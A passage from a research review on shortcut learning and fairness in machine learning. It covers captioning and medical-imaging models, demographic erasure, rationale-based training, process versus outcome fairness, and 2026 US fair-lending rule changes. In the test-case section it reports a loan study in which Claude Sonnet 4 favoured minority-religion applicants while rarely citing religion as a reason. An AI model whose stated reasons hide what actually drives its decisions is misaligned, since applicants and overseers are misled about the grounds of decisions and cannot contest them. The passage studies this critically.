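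An auditor couldn't have told from the location of the evidence which gender the model would misgender more often. The strongest evidence lay on the person in 45.3% of photographs of women and 40.4% of photographs of men. Random points would have landed on the person in 25.1% and 17.5%, presumably because the women filled more of the frame. So the model relied on the person to a similar extent for both, yet it misgendered women eight times as often. This is probably because most training photographs showed men, so the model's guesses from the surroundings were usually "man", which made them usually right for men and wrong for women. A model can therefore use a shortcut about equally for everyone and still make nearly all its errors on one group.

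Equalizer provides evidence that the surroundings caused many of these errors. During training, the researchers covered the person with a flat colour and added the penalty

| p("woman") − p("man") |

which is zero only if the model finds both words equally likely when it can't see the person. A second penalty encouraged confident predictions when the person was visible. This reduced the share of women called men from 34.1% to 13.0%. In photographs of men, the strongest evidence now lay on the person 51.1% of the time, up from 40.4%.

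Some of the improvement came from Equalizer using neutral wording more often. It did so for 30% of women and 36% of men, compared with about 20% of each for the standard model. It identified more women correctly (57%, up from 46%) but fewer men (59%, down from 75%).

### Demographic information in medical scans

Medical scans are a harder case because people can't easily see the possible shortcut. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, which human experts generally can't do. Models that used only age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, so these factors don't explain the result.

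The information was also spread across the image. In most cases, a ninth of an X-ray was enough to identify race almost as well as the whole image. When the researchers hid the regions that an explanation method had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Highlighting important regions would therefore be a poor way to check whether a diagnostic model uses race, since a highlighted region could contain signs of both disease and race.

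The finding doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models accurately predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but not race. It attributes their limited success with race to other factors that differ between racial groups.

A model may also be able to read race or age from a scan without using it to diagnose disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age, and varied how strongly the age task shaped the network's internal features. At one extreme, training made the features informative about age, and at the other it removed as much age information as possible. This gave 125 models per dataset. If models with less age information are also fairer, age is probably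 acting as a shortcut.

The researchers measured unfairness by how much a model's error rates changed with patient age. They trained models to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on the original data, on data with a widened age difference between patients with and without effusion, and on data with that difference removed.

| Training data | Age difference | Average AUC for effusion | Correlation between error in guessing age and unfairness |
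|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | removed | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models with less age information were fairer. The biased data produced the highest average score and by far the strongest sign of a shortcut, so overall accuracy was misleading. But an ordinary fairness check would have revealed the shortcut, because error rates already differed by age on test data.

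Brown and colleagues compared models trained on different data and found that the amount of age information in a model was a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

A similar test found a shortcut based on race in models that detect an enlarged heart. For a model that diagnoses acne, performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age, but the correlation with age information was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause this difference. That seems a little too confident, because the correlation is nearly as strong as the −0.22 they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

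### Errors at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the test described above. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, demographic attribute, training method, settings and random seed. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

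Many gaps were visible before any shift. On the Boston data, the rate of missed disease differed between age groups by up to 30 percentage points. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reports a 43-point difference between age groups for eye scans, but gaps below 2 points for skin images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that one model performed better for men than for women in all three X-ray collections that allowed the comparison.

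One example does follow the predicted pattern. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart. On the Boston X-rays, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

This shows that equal error rates at one hospital can become unequal at another. Yang and colleagues didn't measure what evidence this model used for women and for men, so we can't tell whether unequal reliance was the reason. Other shortcuts could also be involved. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists scanner models, rulers and chest drains among the things models have relied on, and these can change between hospitals.

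The stronger evidence comes from comparing many models. Models with a small gap on the Boston data did not reliably have a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the Boston gap and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more.

The researchers then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the Boston data, and tested each choice in 42 settings with new data. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on the new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is far too small to come from 42 settings. The calculation probably counts 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations, so the p-value is a poor measure of how reliable the advantage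 is.

Even so, the result supports part of the argument, since a measurement from inside the model helped predict later unfairness when error rates alone did not. However, this measured how well a classifier could identify a patient's group from the model's features, not how much each diagnosis depended on that information or whether that dependence differed between groups.

### Does removing the information help?

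If less demographic information goes with smaller gaps later, developers might try to remove it completely, but the results from 2026 are mixed. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased information about sex, race and age from the features of chest X-ray models. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. Because the erasure was a direct intervention, this is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, although the researchers measured the effect on held-out patients from the same collection.

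Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that complete removal can create new errors. If a model's features have the same distribution in two groups, its predictions do too. It must then predict disease equally often in both groups, even if one group has more disease. With π for the share of each group that has the disease and e for its error rate,

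e_A + e_B ≥ | π_A − π_B |

If 30% of group A and 10% of group B have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all of those errors could be in one group.

The researchers tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half the positive cases from one group to make the groups' rates differ. On a Dutch tabular dataset, removing group information increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. On the X-ray tasks, the gaps narrowed from 0.10 to 0.05 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. The removal of group information was less complete on the X-ray tasks, which may be part of the reason.

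A milder method makes the features similar only among people with the same correct label. On the X-ray tasks, it reduced the gaps further, to 0.02 and 0.01. It also performed better under one kind of distribution shift. The researchers trained models on data where both groups had equal rates of the positive label, then tested them on data where the rates increasingly differed. The error gap stayed small, at 0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after it. This experiment measures group errors before and after a shift, but the researchers simulated the shift and changed only how common the positive label was.

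Demographic information can also overlap with real signs of disease. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, for example, so erasing age might erase evidence of glaucoma. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) separates the two by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex can't help a classifier tell the patients in a pair apart, so if erasing them still lowers accuracy, the erased information must have included signs of disease.

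Erasing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task before matching. The largest drop was 0.09 AUC, on the glaucoma dataset PAPILA. After matching, no drop was larger than the 0.005 that the test can reliably detect, so Sharma attributes all the earlier drops to shortcuts. The evidence is weakest for PAPILA, which had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.

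Sharma also fine-tuned one of the models on PAPILA. Its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes followed the patient's age nearly twice as closely as before. With a fixed cut-off, it would therefore tend to give more false alarms for healthy older people, and a clinic with many such patients would notice this most.

### Do human rationales make models more robust?

If relying on poor evidence makes a model fragile, teaching it to use the evidence people mark should make it more robust. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by training BERT and DeBERTa with a penalty for any mismatch between the model's attention and the words marked in human rationales, as in the earlier hate-speech experiments. The tasks were judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and identifying a writer's stance on a topic. They tested each model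 on data like its training data and on datasets from other sources.

Earlier studies reported benefits from this kind of training but did not compare it with training on random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues made that comparison, using as many random words as people had marked and avoiding the marked words where possible. The random words often helped just as much, mostly when there was little training data. The researchers suggest that both kinds of training add noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its examples. Better performance on new data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use people's reasons.

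Human rationales did have an advantage when the data contained a strong shortcut. The researchers changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three-quarters of 500 film reviews, so that sentences ended in exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. As in HANS, a model that relies on the shortcut gets the reversed ones wrong. Scores are F1.

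| Model | Words used to train attention | Reversed punctuation, 25% of training reviews altered | Reversed, 50% altered | Reversed, 75% altered | Ordinary reviews, 75% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa | None | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa | Human rationales | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
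| DeBERTa | Random | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

These figures are for one way of measuring the mismatch in each model, and some alternatives showed smaller benefits or none. The clearest gain was BERT's score on ordinary reviews, which rose from 0.55 to 0.83 with human rationales but only to 0.57 with random words. The training reduced reliance on punctuation but did not eliminate it, since BERT still got most reviews wrong when the punctuation was reversed.

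SHAP explanations matched human rationales no better after the training, even though the models' behaviour had clearly improved. An auditor who compared explanations with human rationales would have missed a real difference in how the models coped with new data. This is a problem for the prediction about groups, which depends on measured differences in explanations indicating which errors to expect.

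The study also didn't compare demographic groups. A model trained with rationales from older annotators only might become more robust on reviews that express opinions the way those annotators do, and gain less on others. Comparing models trained with different groups' rationales would be useful, because only the rationales would differ.

### How direct is the link?

None of these studies measures an explanation gap between groups and then shows that it predicts unequal errors after a distribution shift. Yang and colleagues come closest. They measured demographic information in the features on the original data and errors by group at new hospitals, but they did not measure explanations. Burns and colleagues compared where the evidence lay for women and men, but the comparison did not indicate the large gap in errors.

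*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) used SHAP explanations to check whether the features of a chest X-ray model pushed a diagnosis in the same direction for different demographic groups. Researchers could take such measurements for many models and see whether they predict how each group's error rate changes at a new hospital. Highlighted regions are a poor guide to a model's use of race, so researchers might do better to erase demographic information and measure how much each group's diagnoses change.

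There is much better evidence that shortcuts cause unequal errors than that hidden shortcuts cause them later. Errors fell for women when Burns and colleagues trained a captioning model to rely less on the surroundings, and differences between age groups shrank when Askari and Golnari erased demographic information. In both cases, though, comparing error rates by group on the original test data would have revealed the problem, as it did for the male nurses and female surgeons in the skewed biographies. The Stanford model is the clearest example here of a gap that appeared only at a new hospital, and nobody has established what caused that gap.

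## When is a difference in reliance unfair?

Nobody has yet shown that hidden differences in reliance later cause unequal errors, so it matters whether such differences are unfair in themselves. People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about this because they disagree about what fairness is meant to protect.

### Fair results

On the outcome view, fairness concerns how a model's errors and benefits are distributed. Jakobsen and colleagues say this is the usual view in language research, where fairness mostly means equal performance for every group. They trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, and it allows inequality when equality would leave the worst-off group even worse off.

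The best argument for the outcome view is that a pattern of weights inside a model harms people only when it changes a decision, leading to a refused loan or a missed diagnosis, for example. Ruling out certain evidence can also make a model less accurate, and the extra errors hurt people too. On this view, an explanation gap matters only as a warning, and only to the extent that it predicts later errors.

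Totals can be equal across groups even when some people lost out for a bad reason. Ferrara points out that a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel. Suppose a lender's model turns down 20 men in one occupation because they are men, and 20 women in another because they are women. Approval rates and accuracy could be the same for both sexes, yet 40 people would have been refused loans because of their sex.

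### Fair process

On the process view, those 40 people have a complaint whatever the totals are, because it is wrong to use a group marker against someone or to judge one person on poorer evidence than another.

In 2016, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, turned part of this view into a measurement. They asked 100 American crowd workers which facts about a defendant a model could fairly use to predict reoffending. If U is everyone surveyed and U_f is the set of people who accept input f, then a model with inputs F has

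process fairness = |⋂_{f∈F} U_f| / |U|

which is the share of people who accept every input. A single unpopular input therefore limits the score of the whole model.

| Information used | Fair | Fair if it makes predictions more accurate | Fair if it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
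| Number of juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

These answers don't fully fit either view. Support for using race doubled if doing so improved accuracy, and support for using any input fell if doing so widened the racial gap. But most people rejected using race even when it improved accuracy.

The researchers then trained a model on each possible combination of nine inputs. The most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of people accepted all its inputs. A model that used only the number of prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% of people approved of it. It made about 50 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate model, which someone who holds the outcome view would count heavily against it.

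*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2018 follow-up by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, surveyed 200 people about each input and added data on police stops in New York. In both datasets, models whose inputs people accepted also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers attribute this to the accepted inputs being almost unrelated to race, and warn that it won't hold everywhere. Very liberal respondents accepted fewer of the inputs than very conservative ones, and their approval fell more if an input increased disparity.

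People also object to the use of some information for reasons unrelated to discrimination. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their responses, more than any other consideration. High-school grades, for instance, may seem irrelevant to bail. The researchers could predict with over 85% accuracy whether someone would call an input fair, based on how that person rated it on eight properties, including relevance, reliability and privacy. People disagreed mostly because they assessed these properties differently, especially those involving cause and effect, and much less because they weighed them differently. If that holds more widely, better evidence could settle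 some disputes about fairness.

This supports the idea that poor evidence can wrong people even when it has nothing to do with their group. However, the survey measures what people consider fair, which may differ from what is fair, and it covers only a model's inputs. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a model can have inputs people consider unfair and still reach its decisions about different groups in much the same way, and gives an example based on the COMPAS data. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that judgments about inputs are subjective, and instead compares attributions for similar people in different groups. But a model that judged every defendant by their school grades could easily pass that comparison, because it would apply bad evidence consistently. The process view therefore needs both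 tests, one of the inputs and one of whether the model uses them in the same way across groups.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has a rough counterpart to each view. Disparate treatment, which Ferrara links to process, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact, which he links to outcomes, means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The second link is looser than it seems. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes such a practice as unlawful only if it also lacks a legitimate business justification, so a lender can defend unequal results by giving a good enough reason for them.

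In 2026, federal regulators largely stopped using disparate impact in consumer lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule that took effect on July 21 (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Two civil-society groups sued over the bureau's rule on October 29. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also allow them (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

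For credit cards and personal loans, federal enforcement now depends mainly on how the lender treated the applicant, so evidence about whether a model uses group markers is probably more valuable than before. But neither doctrine seems to cover a model that doesn't use group markers, is equally accurate for everyone, and matches some people's reasons better than others'.

### Reasons that people can contest

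Another position, which could be called the contestability view, is that decision-makers owe the people affected by their decisions reasons they can recognise as such and challenge if they are wrong. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an argument from bioethics that fair allocation of medical resources requires a right to explanation. It also cites research in legal, medical and economic settings which found that people more readily accept unfavourable decisions if they believe the process was fair.

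There is a strong practical case for basing decisions on reasons that people can understand. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her debts can check the figure, correct it if it is wrong, or pay off some of the debt. If the lender refused her because she applied late at night, she can check the time but has no idea why it should count.

Acceptance is a poor test of fairness, though, because a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept an unfair decision. The contestability view therefore depends on explanations being faithful. Rationale alignment measures at most whether people would recognise a model's reasons, and a reason that someone rejects may be the easiest one to contest. The annotators in the audit by age and ethnicity were also judging other people's reviews, and no decision about the annotators themselves depended on the answer. An audit based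 on the contestability view would collect rationales from the people affected by the decisions.

### Three test cases

Suppose a disease usually causes a rash in men and joint pain in women, and most rashes in women have a harmless cause. Among patients with a rash, 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the disease. If equal numbers of men and women have a rash, a model that ignores sex would put each of these patients' risk at 50%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. A better model would use sex, so its answer would change if someone changed "male" to "female" on the record. Failing a counterfactual swap therefore isn't enough to show that a model is unfair.

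The same example is a problem for criteria that require similar explanations across groups, such as Equal Treatment and the criterion in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, because a good model's explanations would differ between sick men and sick women. The process view can handle the case if it requires equally good evidence for each group rather than identical evidence. If the model diagnosed men from their symptoms and women from which clinic they attended, women would have a complaint even if accuracy were equal, because the clinic isn't a sign of the disease.

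Dialect raises a similar issue. If "sick" is praise from some writers and a complaint from others, a model has to interpret the same word in different ways. On the outcome view, it may use the writer's age if that reduces errors. On the process view, it would be better to use clues in the text, such as "sick" describing a soundtrack, especially since some people consider their age private. But for sentiment, the correct reading is what the writer meant, so a reader who takes the praise for a complaint has misread the review, and an audit that rewards a model for matching that reader's reasons would reward the same mistake.

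In the loan study, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions but rarely cited religion as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and say that whether a shift is inappropriate depends on context. Religion seems unlikely to be good evidence in any context that someone will repay a loan. The result is objectionable on all three views: approval rates differ between applications that match except for religion, religion changes decisions, and a rejected applicant would waste her time arguing about her debts.

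The views differ on whether the direction of the effect matters. On the process view, favouring minority religions is as bad as favouring the majority, while someone who cares about outcomes might see favouring minorities as compensation for disadvantages elsewhere. Some American lenders have tried to compensate openly, through special-purpose credit programmes for groups that face documented disparities. The CFPB's new rule bans certain types of these programmes, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says it practically ends them for for-profit lenders. People can at least see such a programme and argue about its merits, which they can't do with an effect that the model's reasoning leaves out.

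### Whose reasons set the standard?

When two groups mark different words, one group may have read the text differently but soundly, tended to mark more words, or misread the text. Only some of these differences are evidence about whether a model serves that group badly.

For instance, both "people standing" and "a line outside" are sound reasons for answering "bus depot". Differences in marking habits are harder to spot. One example in Jakobsen and colleagues' instructions is a restaurant review that praises the food but is negative overall. One annotator might mark "so bad", and another "the service is so bad that it's not worth going". Their reasons are much the same, but a model rationale of "so bad" has a token-F1 of 1 against the first annotator and 0.33 against the second. An annotator who marked "delicious" as evidence that the review was negative would be wrong.

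An auditor can separate these explanations to some extent. They can use random highlights to see how much of a gap comes from one group marking more words. If several members of a group independently mark the same unusual words, carelessness is unlikely. If those words also predict what writers meant in new texts, the group's reading is probably sound.

Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a model's reasons should match each group's equally well. They treat this alignment as a kind of performance, which a fair model should provide to everyone regardless of age or ethnicity. This argument needs no evidence of later errors, unlike their prediction about robustness, which belongs to the outcome view. It does assume that people benefit when a model's reasons match their own.

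The main objection is that a model can agree with people and still be wrong. Crowd workers misjudged many of the HANS sentences, so a model that matched them more closely would pick up some of their mistakes. Equal alignment also needn't help anyone. If alignment is 0.65 for one group and 0.52 for another, a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for the first group. Jakobsen and colleagues cite Rawls's concern for the worst-off to justify measuring the gap, but that concern seems a better argument for raising the lowest score.

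Pooling everyone's marks into a single standard also favours some annotators over others. Suppose eight older annotators mark "great" and two younger ones mark "sick". A majority vote keeps only "great", so a model that highlights "great" gets a perfect score and the audit ignores the younger annotators' reason. Recruiting equal numbers from each group helps only partly, because a majority vote still favours groups whose marks resemble everyone else's. In the audit by age and ethnicity, those were mainly the White annotators.

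Whether a difference in reliance is unfair depends largely on whether the task has an answer that can be checked by something other than agreement between people. A laboratory test can settle a diagnosis, and a writer can say what their review meant, so in these cases an auditor can check every group's reasons against an independent answer. Whether a joke is insulting may have no independent answer. In that case, separate scores for each group are more informative than a pooled score, and anyone who gives one group's reading priority should justify it, for example by pointing out that the joke is about that group.

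### Do people prefer advice that shares their reasons?

If people relied less on a model whose reasons they didn't share, a group whose reasons it matched poorly could be at a disadvantage even when the answers were equally good. The closest evidence comes from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026), which studied people's choice of AI advisors.

The researchers gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a work presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because it shows care. Another recommended the party because attending would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended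 staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself.

| Advisor | Recommends the option the person's values favour | Argues from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | Yes | No | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | No | Yes | 40% |

People most often wanted to ask the reason-aligned advisor, which shared their values but recommended the other option. The researchers suggest that they may have wanted a different view based on what they care about. This preference faded when people chose advisors for new tasks without seeing any replies. The fully aligned advisor gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the reason-aligned one, and no advisor was clearly ahead. People also became less willing to use any advisor as it got more control. They declined all three in 12% of cases when they would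 only consult an advisor, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them.

Accuracy parity with unequal reasons corresponds to a different comparison, between two advisors who give the same recommendation but only one of whom shares the person's reasons. The difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 7.2), and 4.9 points in the later tasks. Neither was significant. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer matching reasons when the recommendation is the same, although it can't rule out a modest preference.

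The study is weak evidence about poorly served groups in other ways too. Its "reasons" are personal values in a written argument, whereas rationale audits examine the words that count as evidence. The choices were hypothetical, the main analysis doesn't compare demographic groups, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice.

A direct test would show people from different groups the same model answers, with either their own group's words or another group's highlighted. It would record how often they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. In earlier research cited by Park and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. If familiar reasons have that effect, the group whose reasons the model matches best could also be the group most easily misled by its mistakes.
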